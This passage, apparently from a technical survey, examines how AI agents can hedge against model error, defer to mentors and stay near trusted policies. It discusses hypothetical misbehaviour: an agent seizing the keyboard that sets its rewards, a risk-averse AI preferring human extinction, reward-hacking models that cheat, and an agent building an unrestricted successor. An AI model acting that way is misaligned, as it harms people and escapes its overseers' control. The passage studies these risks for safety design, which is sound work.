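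The critics, Larry Epstein and his co-authors, preferred to give each period its own budget. This also keeps the agent consistent, but the designer must set every budget in advance, including how each one should vary with circumstances. Their procedure enlarges the set of models until it has the required structure. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* warns that the enlarged set can make the decision problem degenerate if the agent also hedges against all its models being wrong.

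### How fear changes the reading of news

A consistent agent can still react to evidence in a lopsided way. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty*, describe a consumer who considers two models of growth in US consumption. In one model, 99% of a deviation in growth carries over to the next quarter, while in the other about half does. They chose the remaining parameters so that both models fit the data from 1948 to 2009 equally well, which means a Bayesian who starts with even odds on the two models also ends with even odds.

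The consumer updates its beliefs in the ordinary way but doubts the result, so when making decisions it shifts probability towards the model under which its prospects are worse. If the persistent model's value is lower by D, the consumer multiplies that model's odds by exp(λD). The persistent model is usually the worse one because bad shocks last so long under it. D is large after a run of poor growth, since the persistent model predicts that the slump will continue, and shrinks after a run of good growth, when it predicts that the boom will continue.

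Suppose λ is 1, the Bayesian odds are even, and D is 3 in bad times and 1 in good times. The consumer then acts as though the persistent model had a probability of 0.95 in bad times and 0.73 in good times. Hansen and Sargent say that a pessimist expects good news to be temporary and bad news to last. They call such beliefs fragile because the tilted probabilities are sensitive to news.

Several quarters of strong growth are evidence for persistence, so they raise the Bayesian probability of the model the consumer fears. For this reason, when Hansen and Sargent apply their model to US data, the consumer sometimes fears good news about growth.

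Hansen and Sargent use the mechanism to explain why investors demand more compensation for uncertainty in bad times. In a later paper, *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (2019), they find a similar pattern with a broader set of models. They describe their 2010 example as highly stylised, and it shows how fear of misspecification would affect prices, not that investors reason this way. Designers choose whether an artificial agent has this mechanism. An agent built like this consumer would become more cautious after a setback than the evidence alone justified, and would relax only partly after a success.

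The consumer tilts its probabilities afresh each time and never stores the result. An agent that fed its tilted odds into the next update would compound the tilt. With λ and D both equal to 1, this would move it from even odds to about 22,000 to 1 after ten observations that favoured neither model.

### Keeping two sets of predictions

An agent that hedges this way needs one set of predictions for learning and for people to read, and another for choosing actions. The first set comes from the baseline, or from the agent's Bayesian average over its models. The second consists of worst cases, each of which should be labeled with its action. If the coin agent reported its worst case for tails as a forecast, people would think it expected heads 60% of the time. A second system that trusted this forecast would bet on heads and, if the baseline were right, lose 0.2 a round.

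Central banking may provide an example of this mix-up. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, publishes forecasts after seeing those of the Federal Reserve's staff. Christina and David Romer found in 2008 that the committee's forecasts had larger errors than the staff's and added essentially no useful information to them, yet the differences between the two helped predict policy. They concluded that the committee might be acting on information of little or negative value, and suggested that it take the staff's forecasts as given.

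Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, argue that the committee was publishing worst-case scenarios. They simulated a committee that distrusts its staff's model and found the same pattern. The committee's mean squared error for inflation was 4.26, against 3.36 for the staff, and the best combined prediction gave the committee's forecast a weight close to zero.

One of the Romers' findings seems to conflict with this account. On average, the committee forecast inflation 0.13 percentage points higher than the staff did, but unemployment 0.06 points lower, which sounds optimistic. In Ellison and Sargent's model, low unemployment combined with high inflation can be a sign of lasting trouble, so it can be part of a worst case. However, they had to choose the committee's degree of fear to match these averages, so the match is weak evidence. They also concede that it is debatable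 whether committee members see their work this way. If their reading is right, the outsiders who proposed taking forecasting away from the committee mistook its caution for incompetence.

The same signs would reveal a mix-up in an artificial agent. Its published predictions would be less accurate than its baseline, add no information to it, and lean towards outcomes that are bad for its plans. The gap between the predictions and the baseline would also predict the agent's actions. A designer can also test this directly by asking the agent about something its actions can't affect, such as the coin, while it considers different bets. The answer should stay at 0.4. If it moves to 0.6 for one bet and 0.23 for another, or changes when the designer adjusts λ or the stakes, worst-case reasoning is affecting the forecasts.

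Comparing errors works only when the baseline is roughly right. In the running example, the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so the worst case for tails would predict better than the baseline. A worst case that keeps predicting better than the baseline is a sign that the baseline is wrong, and a designer can detect this by recording the two separately.

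## Checking whether hedging makes the agent cautious or bold

Hedging makes the agent more cautious in the coin game, where it stops betting sooner the more model error it guards against. Staying out is an unusually safe action, because it pays 0 under every model. If holding back could itself turn out badly, an agent that plans for the worst may act more forcefully than one that trusts its model.

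### One control problem, two answers

Suppose an agent wants to cancel a disturbance of size y. It chooses an action of size x, which has an effect of ax, and its loss is (y − ax)². If it knows that a is 1, it chooses x = y and its loss is zero.

Now suppose it knows only that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5. One option is to treat every value in this range as equally likely and minimise the average loss. If a has mean m and variance s², the average loss is

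E[(y − ax)²] = (y − mx)² + s²x².

The first term is the error at the average effect, and the second is the extra variability that comes with a larger action. The solution, which Sims uses as his simplest example of parameter uncertainty, is

x = my / (m² + s²).

Here m is 1 and s² is 1/12, so the agent chooses about 0.92y. It chooses less than y because, starting from x = y, a slight cut in x reduces the variability by more than it adds to the average error. Economists call this weaker response attenuation, and William Brainard drew attention to it in 1967.

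A maxmin agent with the same range minimizes the largest possible loss, which occurs at one end of the range. If a is 0.5, the action falls short by y − 0.5x, and if a is 1.5, it overshoots by 1.5x − y. The larger of these errors is smallest when they are equal, at x = y. The agent therefore acts as it would if it knew that a was 1, without the caution that averaging produced. Choosing y instead of 0.92y lowers the worst loss from 0.29y² to 0.25y², but raises the average loss from 0.077y² to 0.083y².

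The multiplier rule gives answers between these two. Suppose y is 1 and the baseline model treats all values of a from 0.5 to 1.5 as equally likely. The agent chooses 0.92 when λ is close to zero, about 0.96 when λ is 10, and values approaching 1 as λ grows without limit. A larger λ means the agent hedges more against model error, so hedging makes this agent bolder.

Full-strength action can also be the best worst-case policy when the agent learns as it goes. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) studies a controller that has to act while it is uncertain how much of any deviation will carry over to the next step. The controller tracks the range of carry-over values still consistent with its data and cancels the whole deviation predicted by the midpoint of that range. The paper proves that no other controller has a better worst case.

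### Bolder interest rates

Economists found a larger effect of this kind when they first applied robust control to monetary policy. In *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, Onatski and Stock (2002) used a two-equation model of the US economy, estimated from quarterly postwar data. In the first equation, inflation depends on its own past values and on the output gap, the difference between actual and potential output. In the second, the output gap depends on its own past values and on the interest rate minus inflation.

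The central bank in the model sets its interest rate by multiplying the past year's average inflation by one number and the output gap by another, then adding the results. Onatski and Stock looked for the best pair of numbers, first assuming the model was correct, then allowing for several sets of possible errors.

| Errors the bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
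|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Model errors and shocks together, judged by squared deviations | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Model errors and shocks together, judged by the largest deviation | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Errors in all the model's relationships, which may change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Errors only in how inflation and output affect each other, which may change over time | 3.0 | 1.73 |

If average inflation rises by one percentage point, the boldest of these banks raises its interest rate by 6.42 points, while a bank that trusts the model raises it by 2.71. Onatski and Stock don't think the broadest sets are the most suitable, because their worst cases can come entirely from bad shocks, with no error in the model. They prefer the set that allows errors that change over time in every relationship. With that set, the bank responds about 18% more strongly to inflation and 46% more strongly to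 the output gap than a bank that trusts the model.

Robust policies were bolder in most cases, but not all. When the errors stayed fixed over time, the policy that withstood the largest errors responded less to inflation than the ordinary optimal policy did, and about as much to the output gap. Onatski and Stock also analysed a simpler model in which the bank was unsure only about how strongly the output gap affects inflation. In that model, no policy was more robust than the ordinary one.

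They attribute the boldness to the worst case such a bank faces, an economy that is unstable when left alone and barely responds to interest rates. Only a strong policy could control it. The same policy makes the economy volatile if the original model was roughly right, but a worst-case rule gives that volatility no weight as long as the unstable economy would be worse.

### What decides the direction

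Several other early studies also found that robust policies were aggressive. Barlevy argues that this result came from the particular models they used, although some readers took it to be a general feature of worst-case reasoning. He supports this by applying the maxmin rule to Brainard's problem. If every possible value of a is positive, the agent divides y by the midpoint of the range. If a might be negative, so that the action could make things worse, the agent does nothing.

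The next table compares the two methods for several ranges. The averaging agent treats all values in the range as equally likely.

| Possible values of a | Response when averaging | Response to the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1.00y | 1.00y |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.92y | 1.00y |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 1.22y | 1.43y |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.58y | 0.67y |
| 0.01 to 1.99 | 0.75y | 1.00y |
| −0.01 to 2.01 | 0.75y | 0 |

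If the designer's baseline is a = 1, the agent responds more boldly when its range for a extends mostly below 1, and more weakly when the range extends mostly above 1. Both methods do this, because an agent that suspects its action is weak has reason to do more. As long as the agent knows the sign of a, the worst-case response is always larger than the averaging response, because the averaging agent also tries to limit variability.

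In the last two rows, the range grows by only 0.02 at each end, yet the maxmin agent goes from a full response to none. With the wider range, doing nothing instead of responding fully lowers its worst loss from 1.02y² to y². But if a were 1, a full response would remove the disturbance. Barlevy acknowledges that some people may dislike a rule that gives up so much in other cases for a slightly better worst case.

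Doubt about how long disturbances last can instead make the agent bolder. In another of Barlevy's examples, a policymaker sets policy in proportion to the last disturbance, but doesn't know what fraction of it will carry over to the next period. Suppose the fraction is between 0.4 and 0.8. By Barlevy's method, the best worst-case response is about 0.64 of the last disturbance, which is above the midpoint of 0.6. Persistent disturbances build up and do more damage, so responding too weakly to them is worse than responding too strongly to brief ones. An agent that averages over the range chooses about 0.63, so most of the increase above the midpoint occurs even without worst-case reasoning.

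When an agent has two goals, hedging may make it bolder about one and more cautious about the other. Barlevy describes a central bank that doesn't know how much output it would have to sacrifice to bring inflation back to target. The bank plans for the case where the sacrifice is largest, so it protects output more firmly and lets inflation stray further.

Having two goals can also make doing nothing the best worst-case choice. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) studies policymakers who have only noisy estimates of what their actions do. In one example, a single action x has effects b and c on two outcomes, each of which should move by 1, so the loss is (1 − bx)² + (1 − cx)². If c equals −b, the loss becomes 2 + 2b²x², and any action is worse than none. Doing nothing gives a loss of exactly 2 under every model, so it is the only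 policy that minimizes the worst-case loss, however informative the estimates are.

Montiel Olea and colleagues still recommend acting. They favour a version of Brainard's rule, which averages over the uncertainty and so responds less strongly when the estimates are noisy. In this example, the rule's expected loss is never more than 8.7% above the loss from doing nothing, and it is far lower when the action moves both outcomes the right way. With one instrument and any larger number of goals, the rule's expected loss is at most 10.4% above the loss from doing nothing. In this setting, averaging protects the agent almost as well in the worst case as doing nothing, and still lets it act.

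Worst-case reasoning about monetary policy favours inaction in Montiel Olea and colleagues' work but mostly bolder action in Onatski and Stock's, because the two allow for different errors. Montiel Olea and colleagues allow almost any error about what an action does, but they assume that the policymaker's forecast of what will happen without the action is right on average. That makes inaction the only option whose loss is the same under every model. Onatski and Stock allow errors in how the economy behaves when left alone, so inaction may be disastrous.

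A designer can therefore predict whether hedging will make the agent cautious or bold by checking which errors the robustness set contains and whether doing little turns out badly under any of its models. These factors can matter more than the choice of decision rule. *Modeling Model Uncertainty* (Onatski and Williams, 2003) warns that different assumptions about the uncertainty may lead to drastically different robust policies.

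### Drastic action as insurance

The most dangerous kind of boldness arises when ordinary life carries a remote risk of disaster that some extreme action would remove. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the research organisation Forethought for making AI systems less inclined to gamble on taking power, discusses the example of a system that values only human welfare and is very averse to risking it. Such a system might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something even worse.

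Forethought writes about risk aversion rather than distrust of a model, but the two lead to the same choices here. Forethought's proposed agent maximises the average of 1 − exp(−αw), where w is its wealth and α sets its aversion to risk. It therefore ranks actions exactly as a multiplier agent with utility w and λ = α would. The same holds if w stands for human welfare.

Suppose that letting the world carry on is worth 10, except for a one-in-a-million chance of a hellish future worth −20, and that extinction is worth 0 for certain. The expected utility of carrying on is almost exactly 10. A multiplier agent with λ = 1 values it at

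−ln(0.999999e^(−10) + 0.000001e^(20)) ≈ −6.2,

so it prefers extinction. Its worst-case model makes the hellish future almost certain. With λ = 0.5, the agent would value carrying on at 7.1 and leave the world alone. The choice flips at a λ of about 0.69, and nothing in the agent's behaviour in low-stakes situations need reveal which side of that point it is on.

The example assumes that the extreme action is certain to work. The multiplier rule can't lower the probability of an outcome that the baseline treats as certain, so an agent that is wrongly certain its plan will work won't hedge against the plan failing. If the baseline instead gave the attempt a 1% chance of causing the hellish future, the attempt's value would fall to about −15.4 and the agent would let the world continue. But a sufficiently fearful agent still chooses whichever action makes the worst outcome least likely, however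 drastic that action is.

Philosophers have reached similar conclusions about human decisions. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) points out that efforts to secure a long and happy future also raise the chance of a long and miserable one. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. The paper leaves open whether to accept that conclusion or reject the moral assumptions behind it.

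Forethought thinks that paying AI systems to cooperate would prevent most of this behaviour. A very risk-averse system gains almost as much from softening a catastrophe as from preventing it, and it could use its pay to do some good even in a bad future. If it thinks it has at least a 90% chance of doing so, it will follow instructions that raise the risk of catastrophe up to about tenfold. Forethought concedes that this isn't a complete solution, because when the initial risk is tiny, an instruction might multiply it a thousandfold. The system would then follow the instruction only if it were more than 99.9% sure of receiving and using its pay.

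Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this degree of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare. It wants any concern for welfare to operate within rules, laws and human instructions. The designer has to set those limits, because risk aversion doesn't provide them.

### Why the designer has to supply a fallback

A hedging agent will retreat to a low-impact action only if one is available and has the best worst case. The coin agent has such an action because the game lets it stay out. In most settings the designer has to work out the equivalent. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that doing nothing usually means keeping to the status quo, not setting every control to zero. A central bank that zeroed its controls would cut its interest rate to zero, and a self-driving car would stop steering. A suitable fallback might be to keep the current policy, pull over,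 or hand the decision to a mentor.

Adding the fallback to the list of options doesn't ensure that the agent will choose it. Suppose the agent with λ = 1 could ask a person what to do, and asking would halve the risk of the hellish future. The agent would value asking at about −5.5, which is still below the 0 it assigns to extinction. It would prefer asking only if that cut the risk from one in a million to about two in a billion. The designer therefore has to rule out high-impact actions before the agent ranks the rest, and specify what it should do if none of the remaining actions is acceptable.

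## Giving the agent a mentor to defer to

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a separate rule for deferring to a mentor, rather than ranking deferral alongside its other options. It hands control to the mentor when every plan looks as bad as possible, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do better. The mentor also does the exploring, which is too dangerous for the agent to do alone.

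### Why an agent should not explore alone

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try everything and keep what works, which is reasonable if the agent can recover from any mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why this fails when mistakes are permanent, using a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result because the first action determines all later reward.

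Learning about every possible environment makes this worse. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run must eventually try every sequence of actions, even those that destroy it.

A pessimistic agent avoids the danger by trying nothing new, but then it never learns which of its pessimistic predictions are wrong. If it defers to a mentor, it can learn from the results of the mentor's actions. Mentoring requires less of a person than vetoing dangerous actions would. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never happen to take those actions themselves.

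### How the pessimistic agent chooses a plan

The agent starts with a list of world models, possibly infinite, and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. Each model predicts observations and rewards from the entire history so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a plan under a model is the average reward it predicts, with later rewards counting for less. At each step, the agent:

1. ranks its world models by their current weight;
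2. keeps models from the top of the ranking until their total weight exceeds a threshold β;
3. finds each plan's lowest value under the models it kept;
4. picks the plan whose lowest value is highest.

This is the maxmin rule with a robustness set that changes as evidence comes in. Suppose the agent has four models and two plans.

| World model | Weight | Running total | Value of novel plan | Value of ordinary plan |
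|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.6 |

At β = 0.85, the agent keeps A and B. The novel plan is worth at least 0.8 under both, so the agent takes it. At β = 0.95, the agent also keeps C, which lowers the novel plan's worst case to 0.1, so it takes the ordinary plan. It ignores D at both settings, although the novel plan is worthless under D. The agent switches plans at β = 0.90 and considers D only at β = 0.98. An agent that averaged over all four models would value the novel plan at about 0.79 and take it.

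### When the agent defers

The agent also has a set of mentor models, which are guesses about how the mentor behaves, and it updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world model and one mentor model at random according to their weights, and calculates the value the mentor's behaviour would have if both were right. It defers if this value exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

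In the example, suppose β is 0.95, the agent is sure that the mentor would follow the novel plan, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent's own best plan is worth 0.6. The agent draws A 60% of the time. Under A, the mentor's plan is ahead by 0.3, and the agent defers if the margin is smaller than that, which has a 15% chance. It draws B 30% of the time, when the lead is 0.2 and the chance of deferring is 10%. Under C and D, the mentor's plan looks worse than the agent's, so the agent doesn't defer. Overall, it defers on 12% of steps.

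The agent lets the mentor do something that the agent won't yet do itself, and learns from the result. If that result is ten times as likely under A and B as under C and D, the total weight on A and B rises from 0.90 to 0.989. The agent then drops C, and if the plans' values haven't changed, it takes the novel plan on its own.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Besides realizability, Cohen and Hutter assume that the mentor's true policy is one of the agent's mentor models, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. They then prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is in the limit at least as high as the mentor's.

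This test compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from wherever the agent has ended up. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent already in Hell would pass it, because nobody could do better from there. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent is safe.

Under the same assumptions, the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter don't say how quickly, and the result applies to deference that prevents harm as well as to deference that is merely overcautious.

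Their safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened before and that a program could detect, within a certain limit on computation, from the history and the agent's latest action. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. They only need a model class rich enough to include models that can detect it.

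The theorem covers events that an action causes immediately. In an online post about Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen explains that taking an action that will probably lead to E later also counts as an event, but detecting that event may take more computation than the limit allows.

### Why unprecedented events look bad to the agent

The proof relies on a "doom model" for E, which matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, the doom model and the true model make identical predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights, and the agent can't rule out the doom model without also ruling out the true one.

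If the doom model's weight is above 1 − β, the agent must keep it, because the other models don't have enough combined weight to pass the threshold. Any plan that would immediately cause E therefore has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another plan, or defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The agent can fail only if the doom model's weight drops to 1 − β or below. Weights fluctuate with the evidence, but the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, and the doom model's weight moves in step with it. If w is the weight that the doom model starts with, then

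P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w.

If w is one in a million, a β of 0.99 gives no guarantee, and β would have to be 0.99999999 to keep the chance of failure below 1%. w tends to be smaller when the environment or the event is more complicated. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions for an initial period, which would raise the weight of the true model and its doom models together.

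### The agent that might seize its own reward

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about an agent whose operators type in its rewards at a keyboard. The agent might consider one model in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another in which it depends on which keys someone presses. The models predict the same rewards as long as the operators type rewards that reflect their satisfaction. But under the keyboard model, the agent gets the most reward by taking control of the keyboard, and perhaps of everything that could threaten that control.

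Suppose the keyboard model has a weight of 0.8 and the satisfaction model 0.2. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0.05 under the satisfaction model, while ordinary work is worth 0.7 under both. An agent that averages values the seizure at 0.81 and seizes the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9 keeps both models, values the seizure at 0.05 and does the ordinary work instead. With β = 0.75, it keeps only the keyboard model and seizes the keyboard.

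An ordinary Bayesian agent might also try a seizure to find out which model is right, whereas the pessimistic agent has no incentive to experiment. Cohen expects that preventing this behaviour would take a much lower β than the safety theorem requires for an event such as everyone being about to die. Cohen and Hutter offer the argument as a motivation for pessimism and don't claim that it settles the matter.

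### A cut-off on weight or a penalty on distance

To limit the worst case, the pessimistic agent considers every model above its cut-off without penalty and ignores the rest, while the multiplier rule includes every model its baseline allows but penalizes models according to their distance from the baseline.

Suppose an agent applies the multiplier rule to the four models in the table, with their weights as its baseline and each plan's value as its utility. It prefers the novel plan until λ reaches about 3.6. At that point, its worst-case weights are about 0.48 for C, up from 0.08, and about 0.17 for D, up from 0.02. D influences the choice at every λ, in proportion to how likely and how bad it is.

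The cut-off can even make an agent less cautious than one that doesn't hedge. Suppose the novel plan is worth −10 under D instead of 0. Its average value drops to about 0.59, so an expected-utility agent prefers the ordinary plan, which is worth 0.6, and so does a multiplier agent with any λ. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 still takes the novel plan because the cut-off excludes D. Rescaling the values to lie between 0 and 1, as Cohen and Hutter's design requires, wouldn't change these choices.

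The cut-off works better when the baseline is wrongly certain. The multiplier agent in the extinction example couldn't doubt that the extreme action would work. With β high enough, a pessimistic agent would keep a doom model for that action, however sharply the model disagreed with the others. It would then choose a less extreme plan with a positive worst case, or defer to the mentor.

A pessimistic agent also becomes less cautious as its models predict well, which is useful only if one of them is true. With β = 0.95, the coin agent would drop the 0.9 model after about 13 typical tosses and then bet on tails.

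### Whether a safe agent would still be useful

Cohen and Hutter show that the agent can outperform its mentor in a simple case. The mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the agent earns 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An imitator, even a pessimistic one, would aim to copy the mentor's coin tosses.

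Cohen and Hutter have only informal arguments that this would carry over to complicated environments. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any regularity that its evidence makes at least 99% certain, and they believe, with some hesitation, that people very often overlook such regularities.

Cohen expresses less confidence in the online post. The ideal agent requires far too much computation to build, and practical shortcuts might invalidate the safety results. A more pessimistic agent also needs more observations before it starts to act, and it might never become much better than a human if β is high enough to be safe. One possible shortcut is to train an adversary that takes the agent's plan and looks for a simple world model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the plan.

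Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen and Hutter's design, describes it as a way to handle cases where an AI system meets a new situation and does something unexpected and harmful. Designers usually train a separate model to detect new situations, but this agent uses its own world models. It detects novelty rather than danger, however. Another comment on the design was that such a conservative agent won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. If only an unprecedented act would stop a disaster, the mentor has to think of it and carry it out.

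### A simpler rule for deferring

Ebtekar and Cohen change the range of rewards the agent considers possible, instead of having it search for a worst-case model. The real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It maximises ordinary expected value, but hands over to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or less.

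If the agent assigns probability p to getting a reward of −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance is enough to make it defer to the mentor. The agent's prior covers every environment that a program could simulate, so it always includes some in which a new kind of event is followed by −L forever. It gives more probability to those environments when the event is simpler.

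Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough for the complexity of an event, the agent never causes the event until a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the shortest program that detects the event doubles the L required. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's safety bound, this one doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is. It also doesn't lapse as soon as a mentor sets a precedent, because a larger L requires the event to happen more times before the agent will cause it.

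The expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. The limit is proportional to L, so it also doubles with each extra bit of complexity in the events the designer wants to rule out.

The agent also hands control to mentors at random so that it can learn from them. These handovers become rarer over time but last longer. With γ = 0.99, Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule has a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth. If each step takes a second, the billionth comes after about 32 years. With these random handovers, the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total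 number of steps. Cohen and Hutter gave no such rate for their design.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. It may be unable to achieve anything that is beyond all its mentors. The agent might also build a successor without these restrictions, and a mentor who took over the original agent could be unable to stop the successor. They say experiments will have to show whether any setting of L is both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

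Nobody can compute this agent exactly, so a practical version would have to use a trained predictor. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examines how much of the guarantee would still hold. Training constrains the predictor only in situations that the training data cover, while a planner tends to choose actions that lead to situations where the predictor is too optimistic. The average error can also be small even when the error in rare situations is large. For example, an average error of 0.001 bits, measured by relative entropy, allows an error of one bit in a situation that comes up once in a thousand training runs.

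Suwandi derives a more cautious threshold at which the approximate agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. But Suwandi also gives a counterexample showing that an agent that defers at exactly the right moments can still fail to avoid events that the ideal agent avoids.

### Asking for help without a model of the world

Both designs assume realizability. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no world models. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. The goal is for the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help shrinks.

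They replace realizability about the world with an assumption they call local generalization. Under this assumption, if the mentor's action was safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar input, with a loss in safety at most proportional to the distance between the two.

Having a mentor isn't enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections and chooses the safe action separately for each, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to learn about another. Suppose there are 10,000 equal sections and a million rounds, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions. It has to guess in about 90% of rounds, and about half of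 those guesses, or 450,000, are wrong. If the chance that a wrong guess causes a catastrophe equals the input's distance from the nearest edge of its section, that chance averages only 1 in 40,000. Over 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The agent succeeds if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where mistakes aren't catastrophic. It learns to predict the mentor by asking occasional questions, so it makes few mistakes. It also asks whenever it hasn't seen the mentor take the action it is considering on a similar input, which limits the harm from each mistake. If each input is described by n numbers, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is lower than the mentor's by an amount that shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of rounds.

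Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents whose actions permanently change their situation and who must both earn rewards and avoid disaster. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes every decision, so an agent that ends up in Hell no longer meets the standard. Over T steps, the total reward the agent loses and the number of questions it asks both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question go to zero as T grows.

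They describe these bounds as barely better than proportional to T when n is large. Ignoring constants, T must grow by a factor of 10^(2n+2) for the bound on the share of questions to fall tenfold. That factor is 10,000 if one number describes each situation, but 10^22 if ten numbers do. Starting with a set of recorded examples could help considerably, because the agent wouldn't need to cover the whole space with questions.

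The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. Because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never from rewards, it can't discover actions better than the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 design by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can surpass its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. However, Kosoy's design assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

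### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor may not always be available, and supervising every copy of a widely used system may be impractical. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either commit to a policy it learned earlier or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar inputs have similar rewards, the policy works well on familiar inputs, and the agent can tell how far each new input is from them.

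They prove that an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if some inputs are extremely unfamiliar. Their agent commits only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and it stops committing wherever its evidence shows that doing so causes harm. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, this agent's average loss compared with the best possible choices goes to zero.

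Caution can't help if every input is far from anything familiar. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and committing either earns 1 every time or loses 999 every time. Abstaining doesn't reveal which is true, so the agent can find out only by risking a loss of 999. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should then abstain in every round, which prevents a disaster if committing is harmful but needlessly forgoes a gain of 1,000 if it isn't.

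## Limiting the agent to trusted behaviour and bounded harm

A designer can restrict what an agent may do without changing how it values its plans. One restriction keeps the agent's behaviour close to that of someone the designer trusts. Others block actions that might cause a specified harm, or penalise actions that change what the agent could achieve later.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

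When developers train a language model with rewards, the rewards only approximate what they want, so a capable model may earn them in ways nobody intended. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the most common remedy, a penalty on relative entropy that keeps the model close to the one it started from. The agent maximises

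E_π[r] − c R(π||b),

where π is the agent's policy, b is the starting model or "base policy", r is the reward and c sets the strength of the penalty. In the multiplier rule, relative entropy restrains an imagined adversary who picks the worst world model. Here it restrains the agent itself.

According to *GARDO* (2025), the best policy under this penalty multiplies the base policy's probability for each behaviour by exp(r/c) and rescales the results. Suppose the base policy cheats one time in a thousand, and cheating earns 1 while honest work earns 0.5. The agent then cheats 13% of the time with c = 0.1 and 96% of the time with c = 0.05.

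The designer can also give the agent a fixed budget of relative entropy, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, a budget of 1 nat lets the agent raise that to about 9.5%, and a budget of 10 nats to about 76%. With 13.8 nats, the agent can make the behaviour certain. But no finite budget allows a behaviour that the base policy never shows.

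### Why an imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

The base policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, and it can differ from them in ways that matter. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, but the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The usual training measure, R(person||imitator), is only 0.01, which is very good. If an agent also presses the button 1% of the time, its relative entropy is zero from the imitator but infinite from the person.

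Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a capable agent would exploit this gap. Their argument has four steps:

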